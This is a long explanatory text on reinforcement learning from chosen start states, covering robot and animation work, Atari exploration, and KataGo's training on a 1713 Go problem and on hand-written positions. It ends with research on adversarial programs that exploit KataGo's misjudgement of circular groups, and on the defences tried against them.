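Recorded starts also helped animated characters learn to move under simulated physics. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained a humanoid to reproduce short clips of human movement, such as walking, cartwheels and kicks. At every moment, the reward measured how closely the character matched the clip in joint angles and speeds, hand and foot positions, and centre of mass.

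A backflip shows why the starting point matters. If every episode begins with the character standing, it has to learn the jump before it can practise the rotation, and the rotation before the landing. But a jump without a landing earns less reward than staying on the ground, so early attempts teach the character not to jump. It also can't learn that turning over in mid-air is rewarded until it makes a jump coordinated well enough to do so.

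*Reference state initialization* removes the problem by starting each episode at a random moment of the clip. In some episodes the character is already upside down in the air, with the right speed and rotation, and only has to land. In others it is just leaving the ground. The character learns that these mid-air states are valuable long before it can reach them from the ground, which encourages it to jump.

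Peng and colleagues trained characters with and without starting from moments in the demonstration, then tested both from a fixed starting pose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the backflip scored 0.791 with these starts and 0.730 without them, and the sideflip scored 0.823 with them and 0.717 without. A spinning kick did slightly better without them (0.858 against 0.848), and they made no real difference for walking.

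The animations show that without the varied starts, the character never learned to backflip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, which presumably matches enough of the clip to earn most of the reward. The average scores for flips were therefore only modestly higher with the varied starts. Most of these figures come from a single training run each, although Peng and colleagues report seeing the same behaviour in repeated runs.

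*DeepMimic* picks its starting points at random, whereas Salimans and Chen found it vital to move theirs backward through the demonstration. Task length probably explains the difference. The backflip clip lasts 1.75 seconds, so a random moment in it is never far from the landing, while one in a 15-minute game can be far from anything the agent knows how to do.

### Using the states without copying the actions

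Imitating the demonstrator's actions takes many good demonstrations, because the policy learns only from them, and a small error can take it into states they don't cover.

A method that uses only the states visited in a demonstration can work with a less skilled demonstrator. The recording has to pass through states worth practising from, but the actions between them can be clumsy, since the agent learns its own. Salimans and Chen used the recorded actions only to fill the network's memory, which is why two novices could train an agent that outscored them. *DeepMimic* had no actions to copy, because motion capture records how a body moved but not the forces that a simulated body of different weight needs at each joint.

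*DeepMimic*, however, does reward the character for resembling the clip. In one experiment, the character had to throw a ball at a target in the style of a recorded baseball pitch. When it was rewarded only for matching the pitch, it hit the target 5 per cent of the time. Adding a reward for hitting the target raised this to 75 per cent. When it was rewarded only for hitting the target, it succeeded 93 per cent of the time, but it did so by running up to the target with the ball instead of imitating the pitch.

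The recorded states still limit what the agent learns. If the demonstrator never enters a certain room, no episode starts there, and the agent will find it only by exploring beyond the recorded route. In Salimans and Chen's method, the agent must also match the demonstrator's score before its starting point moves earlier in the recording, so a weak demonstration lowers the standard.

### Doing without the demonstrator

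The method in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) needs only one state in which the task is already complete, such as a key turned in its lock, instead of a human demonstration. From there, a simulated robot arm makes a short burst of random movements, and the nearby states it reaches become the first starting points. After some training, the program keeps the starts from which the arm succeeds between 10 and 90 per cent of the time and makes new random bursts from them, so the starts spread outward from the goal as the arm improves. A third of the starts come from earlier rounds, to prevent forgetting.

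They compared this with drawing starts evenly from the whole region used for testing. Trained that way, the arm put a ring on a peg in about 10 per cent of tests and inserted and turned the key in about 2 per cent, succeeding only when the task was almost finished at the start. With starts that grew backward from the goal, it learned to succeed from many distant positions. Covering the whole region did not help because most of the starts were too hard to learn from.

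The method depends on random movements that can undo progress, as when a key slides back out of a lock. In the blind cliff walk, no action leads one step back, so random movements from the far end would not find the useful starts. The starts also spread in all directions, including unhelpful ones, and Florensa and colleagues suggest using prior knowledge to steer them.

Go-Explore needs no goal state either. The method first appeared in the preprint *Go-Explore* (2019), and *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. The program keeps an archive of game states it has reached and the moves that led to each. It repeatedly picks a state, restores it, presses mostly random buttons for up to 100 steps, and adds any new states it finds. To keep the archive manageable, it groups similar states into *cells*. The basic version shrinks the screen to a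 coarse grey image and puts states with matching images in the same cell.

This search produces a fixed list of button presses that works only in a deterministic game. To turn it into a policy that can cope with disturbances, Ecoffet and colleagues used a modified form of Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm, replacing the human recording with ten of the program's own best runs. The final policies beat the average human score in all 11 of the hard Atari games they selected. In *Private Eye*, the policies averaged 95,756, compared with 69,571 for people and 1,264 for Hosu and Rebedea's agent. In *Gravitar*, where the original backward algorithm had failed, they averaged 7,588, more than twice the human average.

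*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) replaces Go-Explore's archive with a population of randomly moving explorers. When one dies, the program replaces it with a copy of the highest-scoring explorer, or, if several are tied, the one in the least familiar state. The best runs again become demonstrations for the backward algorithm. The search needs far fewer frames than Go-Explore's, and the backward training now uses most of the frames.

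The table compares the policies on two games, all tested with actions repeated at random.

| Work | What people supplied about the game | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and Chen | One recorded game | About 10,000 | Training did not complete |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, basic cells | Nothing specific to the game | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, hand-defined cells | Which room, position, keys and level count as a new place | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
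| Mhammedi and Cohan | What counts as a failure during the search | 196,312 | 101,972 |

The human recording is thus no longer needed in these games. But the highest score for *Montezuma's Revenge* in the table, which exceeds the human world record of 1.2 million, came from a program whose designers had built in knowledge of what distinguishes one place in the game from another. In Go-Explore, this knowledge raised the score about 40-fold in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 15-fold in *Pitfall*, where the cells needed only the room and position. Mhammedi and Cohan have since matched the *Pitfall* result without this knowledge.

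All these scores rely on resets during training, which help a lot but aren't necessary. Ecoffet and colleagues built a version in which the agent has to play its way back to an archived state. With hand-defined cells, it scored 97,728 in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 in *Pitfall*.

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, use no resets to chosen states, no demonstrations and only one copy of the game. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns its own skills, such as descending a ladder or crossing a room, and when to use them. In *Private Eye*, a single skill covered about 600 correct decisions in a row. Wayfarer outscored the agents they compared it with in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. It did not get a positive score in *Pitfall*, and Lintunen and Machado know of no agent that has done so from a single stream of experience.

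### Driving to the starting point

Nobody can restore a physical robot to an exact earlier state. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need to do so by using two policies. A *guide policy*, which can be mediocre, acts for the first part of each episode and brings the robot to a useful state. The learning policy then finishes the episode. At first the guide acts for nearly the whole episode. As the learning policy improves, it takes over earlier, until it controls the entire episode. This is Salimans and Chen's backward schedule, except that the guide brings the robot to each starting point instead of a simulator restoring it. The starting points also vary more than the states in a single recording, because the guide doesn't follow the same path each time.

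In most of the experiments, the guide came from recorded data. Uchendu and Xiao (2022), in *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies*, note that it could also be a hand-written script or a live human demonstrator, as long as it does better than random exploration.

The method helps most when demonstrations are scarce. Uchendu and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that learns from camera images to lift any object from a table or, in a harder version, one particular object. With 20 demonstrations, a policy that simply copied them succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts at the easier task and 5 per cent at the harder one. A standard learning algorithm with the same demonstrations in its training data succeeded in 0 and 29 per cent. Using the copying policy to guide that algorithm raised the success rates to 91 and 54 per cent. With 20,000 demonstrations, copying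 alone reached 92 and 48 per cent, so the method lost most of its advantage over copying.

They also tried handing over at a random moment in each episode instead of following a backward schedule. In the grasping tasks with 20 demonstrations, this did almost as well, at 89 and 53 per cent, and they concluded that reaching good states probably matters more than the order in which the learner meets them. However, in one medium-sized maze, which a four-legged robot takes many steps to cross, the backward schedule scored 86.7 out of 100 and random handover scored 56.2. Together with *DeepMimic* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, this suggests that order matters more as the task gets longer, although none of these studies varied length on its own.

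These results come from simulation, so they don't yet show how well the method works on a real robot. The guide's faults also affect learning. In Uchendu and colleagues' example, a guide that stands still in a maze holds the learner back until the schedule has removed it. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper that applies the method, describes the guide as replacing the ordinary distribution of starts with an easier one.

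### What is left for people to choose

Automatic search finds states with higher scores or less familiar surroundings, but a person still has to decide what counts as failure, and sometimes what counts as progress. For *Pitfall*, Mhammedi and Cohan treated any loss of points as a death and turned off the game's timer during the search. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they added a failure condition because the search had begun to exploit a bug in the game. For a simulated hand that has to open a door or use a hammer, they gave a point for first touching the object and counted losing contact as failure. They removed these additions when training the final policy. Each addition takes only a line or two to state, which is much less work than giving a demonstration, but choosing it requires knowledge of the task.

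Archive methods still use human descriptions of the game. *TopoExplore* (2026) uses Go-Explore's hand-defined cells for *Montezuma's Revenge* and recognizes doors by a colour its designers chose from the game's graphics.

Work on robot hands and arms has similarly shifted from recording particular moments to describing kinds of moments. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts episodes from four kinds of state: the hand reaching, near the object, holding it, and close to the goal. The simulator generates many examples of each, and training needs no schedule or demonstration. In *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026), a sampler generates starting states that satisfy stated constraints. In both cases, a person who knows the stages of a task can supply the starting states without being able to perform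 the task.

Demonstrations remain useful when only a few are available and search takes many resources, and a program can now decide how to use them. In *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025) took starting states from an expert's path through a maze with a narrow bridge between pits of lava. Their program starts more often from states where recent episodes ended early, usually because the agent fell into the lava. With 500 recorded steps, it matched or beat other methods that had 7,500. Choosing evenly among the recorded states, as Hosu and Rebedea did, was much slower and did not produce a good policy in the time allowed. The test covered only one maze, but it supports having a person supply the candidate states and a program decide how often to practise from each.

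*DiscoDemo* (2026) works backward through 20 demonstrations at once. Each has its own starting point, which moves earlier when nine of the last ten episodes from there succeed. This is a much stricter threshold than the 20 per cent success rate Salimans and Chen used. Once the agent has solved half of the demonstrations from their beginnings, all training switches to the task's ordinary starts.

Other work also builds the simulator from the demonstration. *RESET* (2026) takes one successful performance by a real robot, recorded with a camera that measures depth, and builds a simulated copy of the scene and a test for success. It checks the copy by replaying the recorded movements in it. The robot's control program then practises and improves in the simulation, and other robots can practise there without a demonstration of their own. The recording shows the size of an object and the height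 of the table, but one successful attempt is not enough to work out the object's weight or how slippery it is.

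## Training a Go program on positions picked by people

Go players know many positions that self-play rarely reaches and that strong programs misjudge. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, has used such positions in training since 2019.

### KataGo's ordinary training

KataGo normally learns by self-play, with a tree search like AlphaZero's. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, about a quarter of the turns get a full search of up to 1,000 rounds, and the rest get at most 200 so that games finish sooner. The network learns its move choices only from the full searches. It also learns to predict the winner, the final score, and who will hold each point of the board. Training draws on the most recent games, and a new network takes over self-play only if it wins at least half of 200 games against the current one. Games start from an empty board, with random opening moves and handicaps for variety,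 and use no positions from human games.

### A problem from 1713

Go players take turns placing stones on a board, usually of 19×19 points. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying the last empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White gets extra points, called *komi*, because Black moves first.

In 1713 Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, the head of one of Japan's Go schools, compiled the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection of 183 problems for his best students. Many players consider problem 120 the hardest Go problem ever composed. It covers the whole board, and the solver has to work out what the final score would be if both sides played perfectly. After many years of study, the best line people had found gave Black a win by three points.

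The problem centers on a rare formation called a *hanezeki*. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes it as a string of more than a dozen stones that the opponent could capture on the next move. The opponent would ordinarily take them, but in this problem capturing at the wrong moment loses a race between much larger groups, so both players have to leave the string alone and fight elsewhere until the time is right.

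A network trained on ordinary games has learned to treat such a string as effectively captured, so it misjudges the whole position. It also gives low priors to several of the key moves because their shapes are so unusual, so the search explores them too little. A good general sense of the position would not be enough either, because a single move can decide the race and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. Go programs were already weak at large fights and unfamiliar shapes, and this problem has both.

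### One week of practice

Wu wondered whether a program could learn the problem the way it learns Go, by playing it out many times. He contacted Thomas Redecker, one of three amateurs from Germany and the United Kingdom who had studied the problem for years, and asked for their collection of variations. Wu then trained KataGo for a week on 28 graphics processors, starting from its strongest network, as he describes in a post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked.

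| Where the games began | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Ordinary starts | 30% |
| The problem's initial position | About 12% |
| A position from one of the problem's variations | About 58% |

Most of the variations came from earlier human solutions, and some from lines KataGo itself had preferred in the first days of training. Wu included the ordinary games to keep the program good at normal Go. He began with an even split between the problem and ordinary games, then raised the problem's share, partly because its games start on a half-filled board and are shorter, so each one produces less training data.

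Variations branch, so a tree contains far more late positions than early ones. If every position had just two continuations, there would be about 1,000 positions at move 20 for each one at move 10. If Wu had drawn every position with equal probability, nearly all the practice would have been on positions with almost nothing left to play. He therefore made later positions less likely to be drawn, so that each move number came up about equally often.

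Wu gave the program only the positions, not people's opinions about the best moves or who was winning. He adjusted the komi in each game to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, with a small random variation, so a player who lost a single point unnecessarily could lose the game.

The week used nearly two-fifths as much processor time as KataGo's entire 19-day training from scratch. That is a lot of computation for one position, though a week is short compared with the years people had spent on it.

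### What the program found

Wu followed the training by looking at the moves KataGo preferred. In the forum thread *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (2019), started by Redecker under the name Cassandra, Wu reports that the most basic mistakes disappeared quickly, but that for much of the week the program followed a wrong main line that it evaluated as a large win for Black. As White, it then began to avoid the hanezeki and chose a more ordinary fight, which it often lost by 5 to 10 points. Eventually it found the moves that refute the wrong line.

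The episode shows a possible advantage of starting from many variations. If all the problem games had begun from the initial position, White's detour would have taken the program away from the formation it needed to study. Games that began further along presumably kept it practising that formation.

In the last two days or so, KataGo began to favour the "guzumi", a clumsy-looking move that Redecker had found earlier. Redecker thinks this happened late because the move gains very little territory compared with what is at stake elsewhere. By the end of the week, the program had confirmed most of the surprising moves that people had found.

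The program also suggested three new moves in the main line, which changed its evaluation from a Black win by three points to a White win by two, or at least by one. One of these moves, played at move 94 of the human solution, threatens to capture a single Black stone and works only at that moment. By the amateurs' count, it cut Black's winning margin from three points to one.

The new moves are better evidence of what the program learned than the moves it rediscovered. The human variations probably included positions after the guzumi, so the program could learn how good they were for Black without first finding the move. The main line that people considered best did not include the new moves. KataGo also concluded that White wins, although the people who supplied most of its starting positions had concluded the opposite. Because Wu gave KataGo their positions without their evaluations, an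 error in their analysis did not become a training target.

In some lines, the new network's evaluation was still far from the result of playing the position out. In others, it needed tens of thousands of search rounds to find what seemed to be the right move. Human analysis supported the new moves at first, but it was not conclusive.

Wu called the experiment informal and listed the questions it left open. He had done only one run, so he did not know how reliably the result would repeat. He had not trained a network from the initial position alone to test whether the variations were necessary or only saved time. He also asked whether a program could learn such problems more efficiently, or overcome its weakness in large fights and unusual shapes without practising each problem separately.

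Wu had borrowed most of the settings from an earlier run, and he had also begun to give extra weight to positions where the search disagreed strongly with the network's first guess, which may have contributed to the result. According to KataGo's release note, the network is probably weaker than the standard one in normal games, but Wu had not tested this directly. The experiment therefore shows that practice can make a program useful on a problem it had handled very badly, but not how much of the improvement came from the human variations or how much strength the network lost in normal games.

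### Eleven months on two graphics processors

The volunteer Karl Defontaines returned to the problem with a larger and stronger KataGo network. Writing as Friday9i in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, he describes sending each improved version to Redecker, who looked for positions it misunderstood and sent back new ones around the same difficulty. The program practised from these until it handled them well, and Redecker then searched for further weaknesses. Redecker thus chose positions that the current network got wrong, whereas most of the 2019 positions came from analyses completed before training began.

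The run lasted 11 months on two consumer graphics processors and produced a main line of 205 moves. According to Igo Hatsuyôron 120, Redecker's website on the problem, White wins by one point if White moved first in the game that led to the position and no stone had been captured. In *The Solution*, Redecker (2024) gives the margin as two points if Black moved first and White had captured a stone. The uncertainty in 2019 arose instead because KataGo could not yet play by Japanese rules, which sometimes give a score one point different from the rules it used.

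KataGo found the main line in less than four months and kept to it for another seven, despite several attempts to make it explore alternatives. This makes an obvious improvement less likely but does not prove that none exists. According to the website, the program may still be missing a crucial move.

Redecker later trained his own networks. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026) reports that White also wins by two points with these networks. The two projects were not independent, since Redecker had supplied positions for Defontaines' training and used games against Defontaines' network to find his own network's mistakes. Those games also produced other lines with the same final score, which Redecker was still investigating in May 2026.

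### Hints and the flying dagger

In 2020 Wu tried adding a much smaller share of outside positions to KataGo's general training. According to the notes on the resulting experimental networks, the share was 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the network. KataGo used the outside positions either as starting points or as hints.

Starting a game just after an unexpected move teaches the network how good the resulting position is. But when the search starts from the position before the move, it can use that knowledge only after trying the move once, and a very low prior can prevent it from doing so. A hint guarantees that the search tries the move.

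During training, KataGo, like AlphaZero, mixes random noise into the priors with a weight of 25 per cent. Most of the noise falls on a few moves, which are unlikely to include the one that matters. The hint mechanism builds on this by always adding noise to a hinted move and searching it more deeply.

Noise alone is sometimes not enough, because a good move can look bad when the search first tries it. Ordinary training therefore also gives every move the search has tried a minimum number of rounds,

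$$n_{\min} = \sqrt{2\,P\,N},$$

where $P$ is the move's prior after the noise and $N$ is the number of rounds so far. Suppose the network gives a move a prior of 1 in 10,000. In a search of 1,000 rounds, the minimum is about 0.4, so the rule has no effect. If noise raises the prior to 10 per cent, the move gets at least 14 rounds, however bad it looked at first.

Before training the network on the search's choices, KataGo subtracts such forced rounds of search unless the move turned out to be good enough to justify them. The same principle applies to hints, so the network does not learn to favour a move merely because a person marked it.

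A later version, KataGo 1.8.0, also does more full searches in the few moves after a hint. This matters because an unexpected move often works only with the right follow-up. The network learns its move choices only from full searches, so the change also gives it more examples of how to continue.

One target of the 2020 networks was the "flying dagger", an extremely complicated sequence of opening moves in a corner, named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. According to KataGo's notes, the new networks should handle it much better, though still imperfectly. Also according to the notes, the networks may be slightly weaker in pure self-play, perhaps because they had to learn more kinds of shapes that rarely arise there (the capacity trade-off discussed earlier). Wu hoped they would do better against other opponents, but had not yet tested this.

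The ratings in KataGo's history of its training runs show little change in overall strength. The run used no outside data for its first 117 days. Its largest network gained 74 Elo points between days 96 and 117, reaching 1,687. Over about the next four weeks, while Wu experimented with outside data, its rating moved to 1,698, then 1,680, then 1,690. It rose to 1,919 by day 157, but according to the history, this was due to reductions in the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network.

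The plateau is hard to interpret because no copy of the network continued training without outside data for comparison, and progress may have been slowing anyway. The ratings also come mostly from games between KataGo networks, which may seldom reach the positions that Wu had added. They can reveal a loss of general strength but are a poor test of whether the networks handled those positions better. A later version of KataGo's general documentation reports mild benefits against some opponents and a noticeable benefit when people use the program for analysis. It adds that a program can reach top strength without outside data.

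### A specialist for small boards

Wu used chosen positions more intensively for 9×9 Go. In early 2023 he spent a few months using KataGo to build a 9×9 opening book, a large collection of analysed positions. The ordinary networks proved too unreliable because they kept changing their evaluations and finding refutations of their own moves.

He then trained one of them for about three more months on 9×9 games alone. According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, he used three personal graphics processors and starting positions from many sources. These included large trees of positions that the main networks had seriously misjudged, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*.

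The new network was far stronger on 9×9 and handled most of the variations that had caused trouble. The small board made this training practical, since games are short and a search of the same size reaches further ahead. However, Wu changed both the board size and the choice of positions, so it is unclear how much the misjudged positions contributed to the improvement. The training also contained no games on other board sizes, and *Extra Networks* warns that the network will have lost its ability to evaluate them. The training on problem 120 had included 30 per cent ordinary games to prevent this kind of loss.

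Building the books gives a little more evidence about human choice. The program extends a book by searching for its preferred move, then banning that move and searching again, which makes it examine moves it would normally neglect. Wu also directed it by hand towards lines recommended by human analysts and difficult refutations. He reports on the KataGo page for the books that this manual direction never overturned an important result on 7×7 boards, although it clarified many side variations. On 8×8 and especially 9×9, where the program had explored less of the game, both its own search and his additions sometimes changed the evaluation of an opening.

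Even the specialist network left many 9×9 positions uncertain. An expansion of the books in February 2026 corrected more blind spots and changed some lines from draws to wins or losses, or the reverse.

### Who decides what

By 2021 Wu used the procedure routinely. In the forum thread *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, he asked players to send him opening sequences that the program misjudged. About once a month he added game files to the training, and KataGo started games from positions in them. If a move it had overlooked did well in those games, the network learned to consider it.

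People choose which positions the program practices and how much of its training to devote to them, and they can add a hint about which move to examine. The program then chooses the moves in games from those positions, and the rules determine who won. A contributor mainly has to notice that the program has misjudged a position, which is easier when the program's evaluation changes sharply after a few more moves.

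The mistake can be hard to locate. Wu pointed out that KataGo sometimes rejects a good move because it overlooks another good move several turns later. A hint on the first move may then help little, since the search can explore that move and still miss the later one that makes it work. Wu recommended following the variation interactively until the later move appears.

KataGo's official training continued to add corrections to particular blind spots through 2025, according to an entry from that year in its list of extra networks. The entry describes a privately trained network that may therefore fall behind on these corrections, although it may be slightly stronger than the official networks in normal games. The released software also includes tools for preparing hints, as KataGo's *Various bugfixes for search and training* mentions, so volunteers can use hints in their own training. Using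 hints still takes some technical skill. Defontaines used them for problem 120, but Redecker could not get them to work and relied on matches between the two networks instead.

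## Training a Go program against a known weakness: circular groups

Researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's misjudgement of circular groups. Wu then added circular positions to KataGo's training, and the researchers trained new opponents against the improved networks. This tested the weakness much more directly than KataGo's ratings could.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad moves

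A group's *liberties* are the empty points an opponent must fill to capture it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

A circular group is a chain of stones that loops back on itself, usually with an enemy group inside. To exploit this weakness, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. Once KataGo's stones have joined into a ring, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, which is usually easy, but it treats the ring as safe until it can no longer save it. The ring can contain dozens of stones, so KataGo usually loses the game if the ring is captured.

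*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) found this weakness by training an *adversary*, a program that learns to beat one particular opponent instead of learning to play well in general. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved, and it learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained again, and the second adversary found the weakness involving circular groups.

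Training the adversarial program took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97 per cent of its games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, but it loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned its method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

KataGo searched 4,096 rounds per move in the 97 per cent result, which already makes it much stronger than any human. With more rounds, the program checks its network's initial estimate further before moving, so it can correct a mistake that an attack exploits only in short searches. This attack still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched 10 million rounds per move. The network misjudges the ring in most of the positions the search reaches, so searching longer mainly adds more wrong estimates.

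### Why a loop misleads the network

Wu gave the most detailed explanation in *Go has been un-solved*, a forum discussion from 2023. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, meaning that each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass running totals from stone to stone. At a stone in the middle of a chain, it might add three liberties counted from the east, one from the west and one belonging to the stone itself, for the correct total of five.

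This method works as long as the chain has ends. If the ends join to form a ring, a total sent east comes back from the west, and the network may count the same liberties again. A ring with five liberties could then appear to have ten or fifteen. A correct method would have to track where each count came from, which is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity.

Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. A simple rule that fails only on such rings would therefore be right in more than 99.9 per cent of games, so training does little to replace it.

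In a later podcast interview, which Go Magic published in edited form, Wu describes a similar problem with eyes. Players often judge whether an eye is real by checking the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually force the group to fill it. But a group that loops around can live with two eyes that both look false by this rule. Human players also find this confusing at first.

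Wu found good evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgement. When Wu edited many misjudged positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. It did not matter whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the inner group. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, and all three Go programs badly misjudged circular positions.

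The exact faulty rule the network uses is less certain. Wu's test shows when the network fails, but either double-counting liberties or misjudging eyes could produce that pattern. Wu was over 70 per cent confident in the broader explanation that the failure came from a convolutional network having too little relevant data. Training KataGo on circular positions then supported the part about data. Within two months, its move choices and evaluations had changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving.

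### A few games in every thousand

The remedy was to start some self-play games with circular groups already on the board. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that from December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. Go players online found other circular arrangements, and as Wu added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent, still far less than the 5 to 10 per cent of outside positions in the 2020 networks' training.

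KataGo's training site recorded a pace of about 133,000 games a week in 2026, so a share of 0.08 per cent would be just over 100 games a week. Any loss of general strength from so little added practice should be small.

The practice reduced the win rate of the adversary that had inspired it to zero, although this took several hundred million training steps. But when Tseng and colleagues resumed the adversary's training against a defended network, its win rate rose again to 92 per cent. The retraining used 8 per cent of the computation that had gone into the defence, and the adversary won with only a slight variation on its original strategy.

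The researchers attacked two networks in detail. The first, from December 2023, had been trained on circular positions for a year. A retrained circular adversary beat it in 65 per cent of games when the network used 4,096 search rounds and in 27 per cent when it used 65,536. This adversary almost always built the same shape inside the ring, which suggests that the extra training had left fewer arrangements to exploit.

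Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early version that had not yet discovered circular groups. It found a different weakness, the "gift", and won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 rounds of search, though KataGo is superhuman from about 64. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. Recapturing would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so the opponent keeps the gain and brings a dead group back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids.

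The gift attack is much less effective against longer searches. The hand-written circular positions did not address the weakness it exploits, but they don't seem to have caused it either, since Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new adversaries. By May, the circular adversary's win rate at 4,096 rounds had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary's at 512 rounds from 91 to 0 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another circular adversary, which made larger, more oblong rings. It won 75 per cent of games against the May network at 4,096 rounds and 56 per cent at 65,536. Its performance had not levelled off when they stopped training to save computing time.

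Judging by the training computation listed in the paper, the 92 per cent figure seems to come from this last adversary, presumably playing against shorter searches. The "8 per cent of the defence" compares the adversary's retraining, which took about 1,450 days on a single graphics processor, with all of KataGo's training from December 2022 to May 2024, which took about 18,400. Nearly all of KataGo's training was ordinary self-play. If 0.3 per cent of it went into games from added positions, the defence itself used only about 55 processor-days. The attack therefore took little computation compared with training KataGo, but probably far more than the practice meant to prevent it.

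People could also use the new attacks. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website of example games, reports that Pelrine failed more than 20 times before he beat the December network with the first retrained attack, at 512 rounds of search. With the larger rings, he beat it at 4,096 rounds after two failures. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo did almost no search.

### Average and worst-case performance

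The researchers' *threat model*, their assumptions about what an attacker can do, gives the adversary considerable power. It can submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, any number of times, and KataGo stays fixed while the adversary learns. The adversary cannot read the network's weights, and in the games it can only place stones or pass, like any other player. These assumptions are realistic for a program that anyone can download, but an opponent who meets KataGo once, without preparation, would have little chance of finding the same weaknesses.

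The threat model matters because it determines which kind of failure the test measures. Let $d(x)$ be the probability of circular position $x$ in some collection of test positions, and let $e(x)$ be 1 if KataGo misjudges it and 0 otherwise. The average and worst-case error are

$$E_{\text{avg}} = \sum_x d(x)\,e(x), \qquad E_{\text{worst}} = \max_x e(x).$$

Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely positions and practice reduces the number KataGo misjudges from 50,000 to 100. The average error falls from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the worst-case error is still 100 per cent. An attacker needs to find only one of those 100 positions and a way to steer the game there. Testing positions at random would find an error about once in 1,000 tries. An adversary does better because it learns from partial successes.

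In the later podcast interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the problem is still unsolved. Rings differ in size, in their liberties and eyes, and in the groups around them. These features combine in far too many ways for anyone to write examples of every combination, and a particular one can still defeat the network. Wu's description is compatible with Tseng and colleagues' results, because he was describing performance across known positions, while they measured performance against an opponent looking for positions that KataGo still gets wrong.

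An adversary's win rate is also only a lower bound on how often the program can be beaten, since a better adversary might win more often. An adversary may fail because the program is robust or because the adversary's training got stuck.

Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard based on human ability. They call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not rescue it by taking over a few decisions, even if an all-knowing observer chose when the person stepped in. KataGo does not meet this standard because an amateur could take over and capture the group inside the ring in the circular attacks, or decline to offer the stones in the gift attack.

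### Defences without hand-written positions

A program can also practise against the adversary itself, without people having to write positions. Tseng and colleagues tried this in nine rounds, starting from the 2022 network. In each round, they first trained KataGo until it reliably beat the current adversary, with 18 per cent of its games against that adversary and the rest in self-play. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. This method needs no knowledge of Go, but it takes more games than starting from chosen positions, because each game has to reach the critical situation first.

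When KataGo searched 256 rounds, it soon won more than 95 per cent of games against each adversary it practised on, and it kept beating the earlier ones. The ninth adversary, trained after KataGo had finished practising, still beat the final network in 59 per cent of games when the network searched 4,096 rounds and 42 per cent when it searched 65,536. All nine adversaries used circular groups but varied the size and position of the ring and the shape inside it. These changes make almost no difference to a human defender.

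Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries to beat the final network, without access to the intermediate networks. These won 81 and 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 rounds of search, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096, and further training helped little. The original adversary had progressed from beating short searches to beating long ones without such extra training. The nine rounds of training therefore gave KataGo partial protection against new adversaries, mostly when it had time to search.

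This protection seems to have made the network weaker overall. At 4,096 rounds each, the 2022 network that training started from won 66 per cent of games against the final defended network. The large share of games against a strange opponent may have contributed, but Tseng and colleagues also switched off several of KataGo's usual training features and trained the network under only one set of rules.

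Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took about 5,100 processor-days, while training KataGo against them took about 280. Learning to beat a known adversary thus takes relatively little computation, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might become robust if researchers could find many different attacks quickly enough. They also suggest looking for training methods that let a program learn more from each attack.

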